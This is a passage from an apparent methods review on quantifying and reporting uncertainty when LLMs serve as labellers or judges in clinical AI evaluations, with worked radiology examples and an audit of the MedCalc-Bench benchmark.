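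Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the LLM and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tested. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which tested how well LLMs answer eye patients' questions. They fixed the tested systems' prompts beforehand and did not use the evaluation questions to improve them. The same rule works for an LLM judge's prompt.

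### When clinicians disagree

PPI++ and the other corrections treat the experts' labels as the truth, so their uncertainty ranges do not account for uncertainty in those labels. Studies often reduce several experts' opinions to one majority label, which hides the disagreement.

Suppose five radiologists read 100 X-rays. They all agree on 60, and split three to two on the other 40. Two AI systems receive the same score against the majority label:

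| | Matches on the 60 clear cases | Matches on the 40 disputed cases | Score | Expected score with a new panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 24 | 84% | 81% |
| System B | 50 | 34 | 84% | 75% |

System B makes ten mistakes that all five radiologists would recognise. System A makes no such mistakes and loses points only where two of the five radiologists agree with it. Scoring against the majority label therefore makes System B look better than it is and System A look worse.

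The last column assumes that in disputed cases each new radiologist has a 60% chance of choosing the first panel's majority label. A new panel of five would then reach a different majority in about 13 of the 40 cases. System B would lose more points because more of its score came from matching the first panel in disputed cases.

*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate an expert's expected score. If 60% of experts choose the majority label, another expert will match it about 60% of the time. Over 100 such cases, that expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. Someone guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so the test can barely distinguish an expert from a guesser. If 90% of experts choose the majority label, the expert's expected score rises to 90% while the guesser's stays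 at 50%.

They also compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority label from a panel of five other radiologists as the truth. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. For support devices such as tubes, when the panel split three to two, Gemini 3 scored 0.75 and the radiologists 0.72. When the panel was unanimous, Gemini 3 scored 0.76 and the radiologists 0.98.

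Elangovan and colleagues' most striking example, enlarged hearts, is weaker evidence. The F1 gap between Gemini and the radiologists was 0.02 overall and 0.35 where the panel was unanimous. But only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, and F1 depends strongly on prevalence. The gap in simple accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at six and seven points. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of expert agreement, particularly when overall performance is below 80%. Researchers should also report the number of positive cases in each group.

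In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) include dermatologists' disagreement in the score. The dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions, in order of likelihood. The team used a statistical model to draw many plausible sets of true diagnoses, instead of combining the lists into one label, and scored each AI system against every set.

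In one case, six dermatologists were mostly split between haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Two systems each listed three possible diagnoses. Both lists included haemangioma, but only the second system's list included melanoma. If haemangioma were the single label, both systems would be right. When they were scored across the plausible diagnoses instead, the first system was right 70% of the time and the second 100%.

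At least a quarter of the cases had substantial uncertainty of this kind, and a system's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the best and worst draws. Using single labels usually overestimated performance. The size of the variation depends on the assumed reliability of the dermatologists, which the data do not determine, so Stutz and colleagues repeated the analysis with different levels of reliability. A simpler option is to give each diagnosis a probability. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes versions of common metrics, including the area under the ROC curve, that accept these probabilities as labels.

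### Combining the sources

Researchers can include these sources in one range if they plan for it before labelling begins:

1. Write down the LLM version, settings, prompt and number of runs. To make a claim about several prompts, list them all in advance and report the result for each.
2. Label the validation and test cases in exactly the same way, with saved responses switched off.
3. Have several clinicians label the validation cases independently, and keep each clinician's labels as well as the consensus.
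4. Calculate the range with a bootstrap, as when comparing two systems, but redraw the runs and clinicians as well as the cases.
5. Repeat step 4 with one source held fixed at a time to see how much each contributes.

The chatbot example shows how a table of contributions could look. Suppose that two runs again disagree on 10% of answers, and that changing the prompt shifts the judge's overall score with a standard deviation of three points. Three clinicians grade each of the 200 validated answers, and clinicians' strictness also varies with a standard deviation of three points. For simplicity, the table uses the earlier PPI++ range of ± 3.7 points for cases and runs combined.

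| Source | Uncorrected score (84%) | Corrected result (90%) | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of answers | ± 1.3 points | ± 3.4 points | More answers, especially expert-graded ones |
| Judge's runs | ± 1.0 | ± 1.5 | Averaging several runs |
| Choice of prompt | ± 5.9 | About 0 | Validation with the same prompt |
| Choice of clinicians | Not included | ± 3.4 | More clinicians |
| Combined | ± 6.1 | ± 5.0 | |

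The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squared rows, so it is smaller than their sum. Having the judge grade ten times as many answers would narrow the uncorrected range only from ± 6.1 to ± 5.9 points. The range would still be centred on 84%, because averaging over prompts does not remove a bias that all the prompts share.

The choice of clinicians affects the corrected result as much as the choice of answers does. If six clinicians instead of three shared the 600 grades, with three grading each answer, the range would narrow from ± 5.0 to about ± 4.4 points.

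Three clinicians are too few to measure how much clinicians vary. If the study had to estimate the standard deviation of three points from these clinicians alone, their contribution to the uncertainty would rise from ± 3.4 to about ± 7.5 points. A bootstrap that redraws only three people would usually understate that contribution. With so few clinicians, it is better to report the result for each one alongside the range. Researchers can also limit their claim to this panel's judgment, but they must then say so in the report and leave out the clinicians' row.

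### Intervals for single scores

A hospital may also want to know how far to trust the judge's score for a particular summary. *Conformal prediction* gives an interval for a single score. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) describes the basic version, in which researchers compare the judge's scores with the experts' on a validation sample and find the margin that covers, say, 90% of the differences. They then put that margin around each new score. If the margin is one point, a score of 4 gets an interval from 3 to 5.

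The method works for any pattern of errors, but the new cases must come from the same population as the validation sample. The 90% is an average over all cases, so the intervals could contain the expert score for 95% of simple reports but only 70% of complicated ones. Calibrating separately for each type of case helps if there are enough labels.

These intervals can be too wide to be informative. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges that grade answers about images. Intervals that contained the human score about 90% of the time were roughly three points wide on a scale from 1 to 5. They were 4.5 times narrower on a set of image captions that several people had rated. Captions may be easier to grade, but less noisy human labels probably also helped.

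Single-score intervals are most useful for deciding which cases a clinician should check. A hospital could accept the judge's score for a summary when the whole interval is above its quality threshold, and send the other summaries to a clinician.

Intervals for single scores cannot replace the uncertainty range for an average. Suppose the differences between the judge's and the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A 90% interval for one summary's score is then about ± 1.3 points, however many summaries the study includes. But 200 validated summaries are enough to measure the judge's average error to within about ± 0.11 points. Averaging the ends of the single-score intervals would therefore give a range for the mean that is more than ten times too wide.

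## Writing the result so that readers neither overrate nor underrate it

A hospital purchaser may read only one sentence of an evaluation. In the running example of 20,000 head CTs, that sentence could make the same bleed detector look poor or very good. The detector's true sensitivity is 95%, but it appears to be 66% when measured against the LLM's labels. Radiologists labelled a random 1,000 of the reports without seeing the LLM's answers and found 100 bleeds, 95 of which the detector had flagged.

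### The same result in three versions

The shortest version gives only the uncorrected result:

> The detector had a sensitivity of 66%.

A buyer would conclude that the detector misses a third of bleeds, which would be about 680 of the 2,000 in this study, but it missed only 100. A hospital that requires 90% sensitivity would reject it. The hospital might instead buy a worse detector whose extra false alarms raised its score on the same scans to 67%.

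The second version adds an ordinary confidence interval:

> The detector had a sensitivity of 66.1% (95% confidence interval 64.3% to 67.8%) in 20,000 head CTs.

This version can do more harm because it looks more careful. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of scans, but the purchaser would now also think that the study was large enough to rule out a sensitivity of 70%, let alone 95%. If the manufacturer claims 95%, the purchaser would probably conclude that the product performs worse in practice, even though errors in the LLM's labels could also explain the gap. When Chavoshi and colleagues simulated a detector with 95% sensitivity at the same prevalence, all 5,000 simulated studies gave a sensitivity below 95% once the LLM's specificity fell below 95%.

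The full version needs a few more sentences in the abstract:

> After correction for the LLM's label errors, the detector had a sensitivity of 95% (uncertainty range 91% to 99%) and a specificity of 95% (94% to 96%) for bleeds documented in radiology reports. The correction uses radiologists' labels for 1,000 reports chosen at random from the 20,000, and 100 of those 1,000 had a bleed. The ranges include uncertainty from the sampling of scans and validation reports, but not from differences between radiologists. Measured against the LLM's labels alone, the detector's sensitivity would appear to be 66%.

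From this, the purchaser can conclude that the detector misses between one and nine of every 100 documented bleeds, which meets the 90% requirement with little to spare. The main table gives the rest:

| Measure | Counts | Result | 95% range or bounds | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's sensitivity, corrected | 95 of 100 confirmed bleeds, plus the LLM's labels | 95% | 91% to 99% | Choice of scans and validation reports |
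| Detector's specificity, corrected | 855 of 900 reports without a bleed, plus the LLM's labels | 95% | 94.4% to 95.6% | Choice of scans and validation reports |
| Positive agreement with the LLM, uncorrected | 1,850 of 2,800 | 66.1% | 64.3% to 67.8% | Choice of scans only |
| Negative agreement with the LLM, uncorrected | 16,250 of 17,200 | 94.5% | 94.1% to 94.8% | Choice of scans only |
| LLM's sensitivity | 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% | Choice of validation reports |
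| LLM's specificity | 855 of 900 | 95% | 93% to 96% | Choice of validation reports |
| Error bounds on the detector's sensitivity | All 20,000 scans | – | 47.5% to 97.5% | Any overlap between the LLM's and the detector's errors, if the LLM's error rates are exact |

The last row shows what the researchers could have claimed if they had known the LLM's error rates but had no expert labels for these scans. The gap between 47.5–97.5% and 91–99% shows how much the conclusion depends on the radiologists' labels. The researchers should add a note under the table that the detector also flagged two of the LLM's 45 false positives in the validation sample, about as many as expected if the detector's errors were independent of the LLM's.

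### What goes in each part of the report

The abstract should state the number of confirmed bleeds as well as the number of scans. The precision of the sensitivity estimate is limited mainly by the number of confirmed bleeds, so reporting only "20,000 scans" makes the estimate seem more precise than it is.

The main table should include counts as well as percentages, as FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends. A reader who doubts the LLM's reported specificity can then repeat the correction with another value, using the four counts that compare the detector's results with the LLM's labels.

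The methods section should give the LLM's version, prompt and settings, and describe how the validation reports were selected, how the radiologists labelled them and how the results were corrected. It should also state what the correction method assumes, which in the model report is that the radiologists labelled a random sample.

Evaluations also need a rule for counting unclear reports. The FDA advises against discarding a test's equivocal results and suggests calculating performance twice, first counting them all as positive and then all as negative. The same approach works for reports that the radiologists cannot classify. If the validation sample had ten more such reports and the detector flagged four of them, counting all ten as bleeds would lower its sensitivity in that sample from 95% to 90% (99 of 110).

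A limitations section should say which way each problem could move the result. "LLM labels may contain errors" gives a purchaser nothing to act on. This is more useful:

> Radiologists labelled the reports, not the images, so our count of bleeds leaves out any that the original reports missed. If the detector often misses the same bleeds, its true sensitivity is below 95%. The results come from one hospital, and the LLM's error rates apply only to the version and prompt we used.

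### Which figure to headline

When experts have labelled a random sample of the current data, the corrected result should come first because it estimates the quantity the purchaser wants to know. If the LLM's labels add almost nothing, the headline result can use the expert labels alone.

A study that takes the LLM's error rates from an outside source should first report the bounds on sensitivity, then the estimate and its assumption: "The sensitivity is between 47.5% and 97.5%. It is 95% if the LLM's errors are unrelated to the detector's." Putting the 95% first would hide the assumption it depends on.

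Papers should still report the uncorrected figure alongside the corrected one, so that readers can see how much the correction changed the result. A correction of 29 percentage points deserves more scrutiny than one of two points. Many earlier studies published only uncorrected figures, so readers need the new study's uncorrected figure to make a like-for-like comparison. Publishing both figures also makes it harder for a team to apply a correction only when it improves the result.

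Every interval should come with a statement of what it covers, as Fiedler recommends. A short phrase in each row of the table is usually enough. His own paper is a good model because he explains that his intervals cover the split between validation and test questions, the limited size of the validation sample and, in some cases, repeated runs of the judge. To apply the intervals to other questions, readers have to assume that the tested questions are representative. A hospital makes a similar assumption when it uses last year's scans to predict next year's performance.

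### A combined checklist

Fiedler and Arawjo each published a reporting checklist for studies that use LLM judges, with seven and six items respectively. The table combines them and adds three items. Most of the items apply equally to an LLM that labels radiology reports.

| What to report | Why readers need it | Fiedler | Arawjo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures, and any correction method | 66% and 95% can describe the same detector | Yes | Yes, for PPI |
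| Whether the claim is about one system or a comparison | A correction that works for one system can create a false difference between two | Yes | No |
| The LLM's exact version, prompt and settings | Its error rates apply only to that combination | No | Yes |
| How the team developed and tested the prompt | Reusing the validation cases makes the LLM look too accurate | No | Yes |
| How the team chose the validation cases, and how many have each true status | Corrections usually assume random selection, and the smaller group often limits precision | Total number only | Selection method only |
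| Whether several systems share one validation sample | Sharing can make the worse system look better | Yes, with a justification for sharing | No, but his guidance requires labels for each system |
| Who the experts were, how often they agreed and how the team combined their labels | The correction cannot remove the experts' own errors | No | Yes |
| The LLM's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, with intervals | They show how the LLM distorts the uncorrected result | Yes | No |
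| R² and the effective sample size | They show how much precision the LLM's labels add | No | Yes |
| For comparisons, the difference in J between systems, with an interval | The LLM may label one system's cases more accurately | Yes | No |
| The corrected result, its uncertainty range and what the range covers | A narrow range may leave out the largest source of doubt | Yes | Yes, but accepts a p-value instead and does not ask what the range covers |
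| A weaker claim if the LLM performs poorly | No correction can rescue a very poor labeller | Yes, without a cut-off | In his guidance: do not use the LLM if R² is below 0.2 |
| The uncorrected result, with counts | Readers can check the correction or redo it | No | No |
| How often the LLM and the tested system are wrong about the same case, or error bounds | Shared errors can make a poor system look good | No | No |
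| How many cases were unclear or unusable, and what the team did with them | Leaving out hard cases can inflate performance | No | No |

The two lists differ most in how they measure the LLM's quality. One uses Youden's J, which does not depend on prevalence, and the other uses R², which falls when the condition is rare. A report should give both, because readers can use J to judge whether a Rogan-Gladen correction will be stable and R² to judge whether the LLM's labels were worth using.

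Researchers should calculate the effective sample size separately for each result, because a single figure for the whole study would hide differences between them. In the model report, the LLM's labels improve the precision of the sensitivity only as much as about 15 extra confirmed bleeds would, but for the specificity they raise the effective number of reports without a bleed from 900 to about 4,900.

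### Sensitivity or agreement?

The model table uses the term "agreement" for the uncorrected figures because of a naming rule in the FDA's guidance. The guidance is nonbinding and covers applications to market diagnostic tests that give a positive or negative result. It reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, which it defines as the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. When researchers compare a test with anything else, they do the same calculations but call the results *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement*. In such a comparison, either method could be wrong when the two disagree.

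The rule suits uncorrected LLM results well because an LLM's labels are a substitute for the best available method, expert review. "Positive percent agreement with LLM labels: 66.1% (1,850/2,800)" describes exactly what the evaluation measured, and a purchaser is less likely to read it as the share of bleeds that the detector finds.

"Sensitivity" is the right word for a corrected result. When applying the reference standard to every patient is impractical, the FDA allows researchers to apply it to only some and then calculate adjusted sensitivity and specificity. A random validation sample fits this description, provided that the experts' labels are a true reference standard. Labels based on reports written by people who had seen the detector's alerts do not meet this condition.

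Using the word is less justified in a study that relies on older error rates. The FDA accepts estimates from a study without a reference standard only in rare circumstances, such as when earlier studies of similar patients have firmly established the comparison method's accuracy. Few LLM labellers are likely to qualify, because their error rates vary so much.

The term "agreement" may sound reassuring, although two methods can agree and both be wrong. It also sounds symmetric, which it usually is not. In the smaller study of 10,000 scans, the detector flagged 71% of the scans that the LLM labelled positive, but the LLM labelled positive only 65% of the scans that the detector flagged. The report therefore has to specify which group is the denominator. Even if the figure has a more accurate name, the purchaser still cannot tell from it how many bleeds the detector misses.

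The guidance does not cover written answers, but the same principle applies to an LLM judge. In the earlier chatbot example, researchers could write that "the judge accepted 84% of answers" and use "accuracy" only for the corrected result of 90% (86% to 94%).

### How readers respond to uncertainty

Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). This may reassure researchers who worry that a wide range will make readers distrust the whole study.

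In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a number, while others saw the number with a range or with a statement that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with the verbal caveat. Across the four online experiments, verbal caveats lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. Ranges lowered it by 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in the source.

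The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article about unemployment. Readers who saw a range thought the figure was slightly less certain but did not trust it measurably less.

Adding "estimated" before a number did not make people see it as less certain, so "estimated sensitivity 66%" is not an adequate warning. Halving or doubling the width of the range also made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide without more context. A purchaser might react similarly to 91–99% and 47.5–97.5% unless the report explains that the detector could miss up to nine bleeds in 100 in the first case and more than half in the second.

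These experiments measured trust, not understanding. A purchaser who fully trusts "66.1% (64.3% to 67.8%)" will make a bad decision, so it would be better if they trusted that figure somewhat less.

The evidence on graphs is mixed. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) compared bar charts with error bars against other designs in crowd-sourced experiments. They recommend gradient plots, whose colour fades as values become less plausible, and violin plots, which narrow instead. Arawjo adopted gradient plots for his software and left out the dot that usually marks the average, because the dot encourages yes-or-no readings.

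Many researchers treat a p-value just below 0.05 as proof of an effect and one just above it as a failure, although the evidence is almost the same. In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020) asked 113 researchers who use statistics to look at results from an imaginary drug trial and rate their confidence, from 0 to 1, that the drug had an effect. When the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.06, confidence fell by 0.29 if the results were shown with ordinary error bars, but by only 0.15 with gradient or violin plots.

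A hospital that requires 90% could make the same mistake by accepting a detector with a range of 91–99% and rejecting one with 89–97%. But the new designs may help medical readers less, since the format made little difference among the 26 participants from the physical and life sciences.

*Variable Biases*, a study of how scientists interpret common types of graph, asked them to judge whether two datasets differed significantly. Overall, they did best with bar charts and error bars, ahead of dot, box, violin and density plots. Familiarity may explain some of this. The task also required a yes-or-no answer, and the other designs are meant to discourage that kind of judgment.

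None of these studies tested clinicians reading AI evaluations, and none tested error bounds or a corrected result next to an uncorrected one. Applying their results to hospital purchasers is therefore an extrapolation. Researchers could check it by showing purchasers the three versions of the model report and asking them how many bleeds in 100 the detector would miss.

Until someone does this, the safest choice is a numerical range in the text with a plain explanation, which a graph can accompany. Error bounds need a different graph from an uncertainty range. For bounds of 47.5–97.5%, a plain bar without a central mark is more accurate than a gradient plot, which suggests that values in the middle are more likely when the data give no reason to think so.

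### Signs of an inadequate report

A reviewer can often spot problems without access to the data:

- **The report gives a "sensitivity", but no expert labelled any of the study's cases.** The figure is agreement with the LLM, unless the team has justified a correction based on earlier error rates.
- **The interval is too narrow for the number of expert labels.** With 100 confirmed bleeds and a sensitivity near 95%, a range of about ± 4 points is normal. A much narrower one requires an almost perfect labeller, or means that the team treated the LLM's labels as true.
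- **False positives could make up a large share of the LLM's positive labels.** The reviewer can multiply the number of cases without the condition by the LLM's false-positive rate and compare the answer with the number of positive labels.
- **The only evidence for the LLM's quality is an accuracy figure, a kappa or a phrase such as "substantial agreement".** None of these separates false positives from false negatives.
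- **Experts rechecked only the disagreements, and the team then changed its results table.** This is discrepancy analysis, and the FDA advises against presenting such a table.
- **The number of cases changes without explanation.** If the methods mention 20,000 scans and the table adds up to 18,600, the missing scans may be the hardest ones.
- **A corrected result or range stops at exactly 100%.** The formula may have given an impossible value that the team cut off, as the method used by Lee and colleagues does for intervals. The reviewer should ask for the original value, because one well above 100% can be a sign of shared errors or wrong error rates.
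- **The report names a better system but gives the LLM's error rates for only one of them.** The difference may come from the LLM, even if the interval excludes zero.

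## Whether clinical AI research should require this reporting

Research teams mostly decide for themselves whether to measure an LLM labeller's errors and correct for them. Journals could require both steps before publication, and hospitals could require them before purchase. Guidance published in 2026 already covers part of this.

### What current guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators of AI models. The guide advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias. It does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow this advice, find that the grader marks 30% of incorrect answers as correct, and still publish the uncorrected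 score.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a member of the network, goes further on reporting. In its July 2026 post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, it proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also wants evaluators to disclose an LLM judge's prompt and version, and how far people checked its grades. The institute recognises that a judge's systematic mistakes can skew a result, and suggests that human reviewers do spot-checks to catch and correct them.

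The institute's proposed interval does not account for those mistakes. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89% for performance on similar questions. Suppose the answers were graded by an LLM judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. The model's true accuracy would then be about 66%, well below the interval.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. According to Arawjo, the draft calls for confidence intervals. NIST says another publication, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 LLMs on three benchmarks to show how statistical models can often measure uncertainty more precisely. Those benchmarks have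 answer keys, so a grader's mistakes matter much less than in a clinical study without an answer key.

Arawjo objects that such proposals often don't recommend methods. He takes the stricter position that authors who combine human grades with an LLM judge's grades must correct their analysis for the judge's errors.

| Source | Describe how the labels were made? | Measure the LLM's errors? | Include those errors in the result? |
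|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Yes | Yes, on a representative sample | Outside its scope |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Yes, including the judge's prompt and version | Partly: disclose how far people checked the grades | No |
| Arawjo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these documents is specifically about clinical research, which has its own reporting checklists, including TRIPOD-LLM for studies of LLMs, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy, CLAIM for imaging AI and CHART for chatbots that give health advice. A clinical requirement would probably work through checklists like these, since many journals already ask authors to complete them. Some may need new items. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology research, argues that CLAIM and an older checklist, TRIPOD-AI, do not fully reflect how LLMs differ from earlier AI. For example, an LLM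 can give different outputs for the same input.

### What studies report in practice

Many AI researchers do not report even ordinary statistics. In a survey Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported them. Many researchers may also be unaware that they can correct for a judge's errors. When Arawjo searched the full text of a large computing library for "prediction-powered inference", he found ten results.

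That survey was not limited to clinical papers. Clinical reviews have found related gaps in how authors describe the LLMs they study, rather than in how often they check an LLM labeller. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies. None published its prompts in full, three did not describe their prompts at all, and only one cited a reporting guideline for LLM research. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to its included studies and found that many left out details of their data and prompts and few shared code.

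Some of these studies may be older than the checklist. Even so, a new checklist item is unlikely to change much unless journals verify that authors follow it.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench is an example of a public benchmark that uses partly LLM-made labels as the truth. It tests whether an LLM can read a patient's case and calculate a medical score, such as the risk of dying from pneumonia. It covers 55 calculators and has 1,047 test questions. To create the labels, its developers had GPT-3.5 match cases with calculators and GPT-4 extract the relevant facts, then used their own scripts to calculate the answers. A model's numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

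Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the original version in three stages:

1. **Checking the labels.** Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each label and its derivation five times. In 279 cases (26.6%), at least four of the five reviews found an error. A physician looked at seven of these cases and agreed each time.
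2. **Recalculating the answers.** Gemini answered every question five times without seeing the original label. Its answers were consistent enough to use in 887 cases. In 220 of them the new answer differed from the label by more than 5%, and in 66 Gemini concluded that nobody could calculate the score from the case description. Together these 286 cases are 27.3% of the test set.
3. **Asking physicians.** Three physicians calculated the answers to 50 of the 286 disputed questions, with one physician per question. Gemini's answer matched the physician's in 37 cases, and the original label matched in ten.

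When an LLM labels the data incorrectly, a correct answer can be marked wrong. One question asked for a patient's anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood, adjusted for the protein albumin. The case did not give an albumin level, so GPT-4 used the haemoglobin level instead and produced a label of −2.75. The patient's unadjusted gap was 30, a sign of severe illness. A model that correctly replied that the albumin level was missing would have lost the point.

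The team then tested four leading models, which scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised ones.

The 27.3% is the share of test labels that Gemini disputed, not the share confirmed to be wrong. The physicians checked 50 of the disputed labels, and their answers matched ten. If those 50 are typical, about 229 of the 286 disputed labels are wrong, or 22% of the test set, with a 95% interval of 18% to 24%. The physicians may have seen the most doubtful labels, which would make this estimate too high. But the check allowed a one-point difference on low whole-number scores, so it counted some slightly wrong labels as correct.

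The true error rate could also be higher, because 160 cases had no consistent answer from Gemini. Ye and colleagues expect many errors among these harder cases. If all 160 labels were wrong, the error rate would be about 37%. No physician relabelled the 601 cases in which Gemini agreed with the original label, so the audit, like discrepancy analysis, cannot find mistakes that both sets of labels share. To estimate the average error across the whole test set, the team assumed that the two sets of labels agree in all 761 undisputed cases, although 160 of those have no second label.

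The 16 to 23 points are also uncertain, because most of the revised labels came from Gemini. A model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini would gain points for them. But scores against the original labels could plausibly be much too low. If 229 of the 887 original labels are wrong, even a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 74% against them.

All these figures apply to the original version of the benchmark. Its developers began releasing revisions in November 2025, and Ye and colleagues estimate that one of them replaced about 70% of the test questions and labels. A later revision, MedCalc-Bench Verified, still contains errors. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 198 questions, out of 1,100, that a weaker model had got wrong. GPT-5.2 failed on 58. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of these failures to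 faulty labels or scoring and 29 to the model, and could not determine the cause of the other ten. The audit did not check labels that matched the weaker model's answers, so there may be more errors.

Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator code. For example, one calculator never counted points for liver disease because of a misspelled name. Only some of MedCalc-Bench's errors came from an LLM, so it is evidence of the danger of unchecked labels in general.

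Wrong labels can also affect models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one to match the original labels and the other to match Gemini's. On the 50 questions with physicians' answers, the first copy was right 38.4% of the time and the second 51.9%. Those questions came from the disputed cases, where the choice of labels matters most. On three other sets of medical questions, the difference was only about one percentage point.

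### The case for a requirement

Readers cannot assume that LLM labels make a result too low, as they did for MedCalc-Bench. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, had three LLM judges grade answers that physicians had already graded. These are the average grades for two sets of diagnostic cases:

| Cases | Physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
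|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 88% | 71% | 77% | 80% |
| "Landmark" cases | 74% | 57% | 74% | 59% |

Claude was much stricter than the physicians on both sets, but more lenient on real emergency-department cases (82% against 78%). Gemini matched the physicians' average on the landmark cases and was 11 points below it on the journal's cases. A reader therefore could not tell whether to adjust a score up or down just from knowing which LLM did the grading.

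Readers also cannot work out the correction from an ordinary paper, though they can check some results if it publishes its counts. In the letter *Performance metrics and reference standard uncertainty in the CT-LVEF study*, Fatima (2026) did this for a study of an AI system for detecting weak pumping of the heart on chest CT scans. The study's labels did not come from an LLM, but its readers face the same problem. The study reported a headline F1 score of 0.822. From its published counts, Fatima calculated that the score for patients with abnormal hearts was only 0.41 and that the system had found 259 of 846 such patients.

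Fatima could not do the same for errors in the labels. In one of the study's datasets, 26% to 29% of the heart measurements used as ground truth were recorded as ranges or approximations, such as "40–60%", which spans the 50% cutoff. The letter concludes that the effect on the reported performance is impossible to predict "in either direction or magnitude". Only the original team could measure this effect, by repeating the analysis with the exact measurements.

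The consequences can reach patients. In the German audit by Pakull and colleagues, LLM judges often picked a different winner than clinicians did, so a hospital that relied on the judges could have bought a worse system. Genovese and colleagues warn of a chain in which unverified AI systems certify one another without human oversight. MedCalc-Bench comes close to this because GPT-4 helped make the labels and Gemini did most of the checking. The main evidence that the new labels are better is physicians' answers to 50 questions.

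### Expert errors and the cost of validation

A common objection is that expert labels are also unreliable. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 healthcare studies in which people graded LLM answers. Most panels had five or fewer members, and the graders' subjectivity was a common limitation. In a project described by Genovese and colleagues, clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of simple claims taken from LLM-written text but on only 66.6% of sentences written by other clinicians.

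Errors in expert labels are a serious problem for any method that treats those labels as the truth, because a correction can make an accurate result less accurate. Suppose an LLM labels every head CT report perfectly, and a bleed detector has 95% sensitivity and specificity. Radiologists label 1,000 of the reports, including 100 with a bleed. They find all 100 but also wrongly record a bleed in 18 of the other 900. The detector flagged 95 of the real bleeds and about one of the 18, or about 96 of the 118 bleeds the radiologists recorded. Correcting the LLM-based result with the radiologists' labels would therefore lower the detector's estimated sensitivity from the true 95% to about 81%.

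The risk is real, since most of the apparent false positives that Goodman and colleagues rechecked were the human reviewers' mistakes. But they would not have found these mistakes without the validation. In the bleed example, the radiologists and the LLM disagree on only 18 reports, so a second review is quick. If it also includes a random sample of the reports on which they agree, it can show whose labels are better. A requirement should therefore cover how experts settle doubtful cases, and should let researchers argue that the LLM is more accurate if they publish the evidence.

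The expense of clinicians' time is a stronger objection. Clinicians in the project that Genovese and colleagues describe needed about seven minutes for each statement. At that rate, 200 labels would take 24 hours, and 1,000 about 120. Large companies can afford this more easily than small research groups. The expense would be greatest for rare conditions, which need the most labels.

Fine-tuning an LLM judge on clinicians' grades can reduce how much grading people have to do. Buckley and colleagues trained a judge called PrecepTron on two to 46 cases per task. On three of five tasks, it agreed with physicians at least as often as they agreed with each other. On the landmark cases, training raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%, still below the 67% agreement between physicians. Buckley and colleagues used it to reproduce the main findings of five earlier studies without new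 human grading. Researchers who apply such a judge to a new system would still need separate validation cases, because high agreement can hide a bias towards that system.

A reporting rule also need not set a minimum number of labels. A team with 50 labels could publish a wide range, and one with fewer than 15 could describe its result as agreement with the LLM, following the FDA's naming rule. Physicians' answers to 100 random MedCalc-Bench test questions would have measured the label error rate to within about nine percentage points. That is only twice as many answers as the audit collected, and the sample would have included questions on which GPT-4 and Gemini agreed.

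### Misleading or discouraging ranges

An uncertainty range can make a study look more precise than it is. For example, the interval of 18% to 24% for the share of wrong MedCalc-Bench labels accounts for the uncertainty from checking only 50 disputed labels, but not for the 160 cases without a consistent answer. If the labels in all 160 were wrong, the upper end would rise to about 40%.

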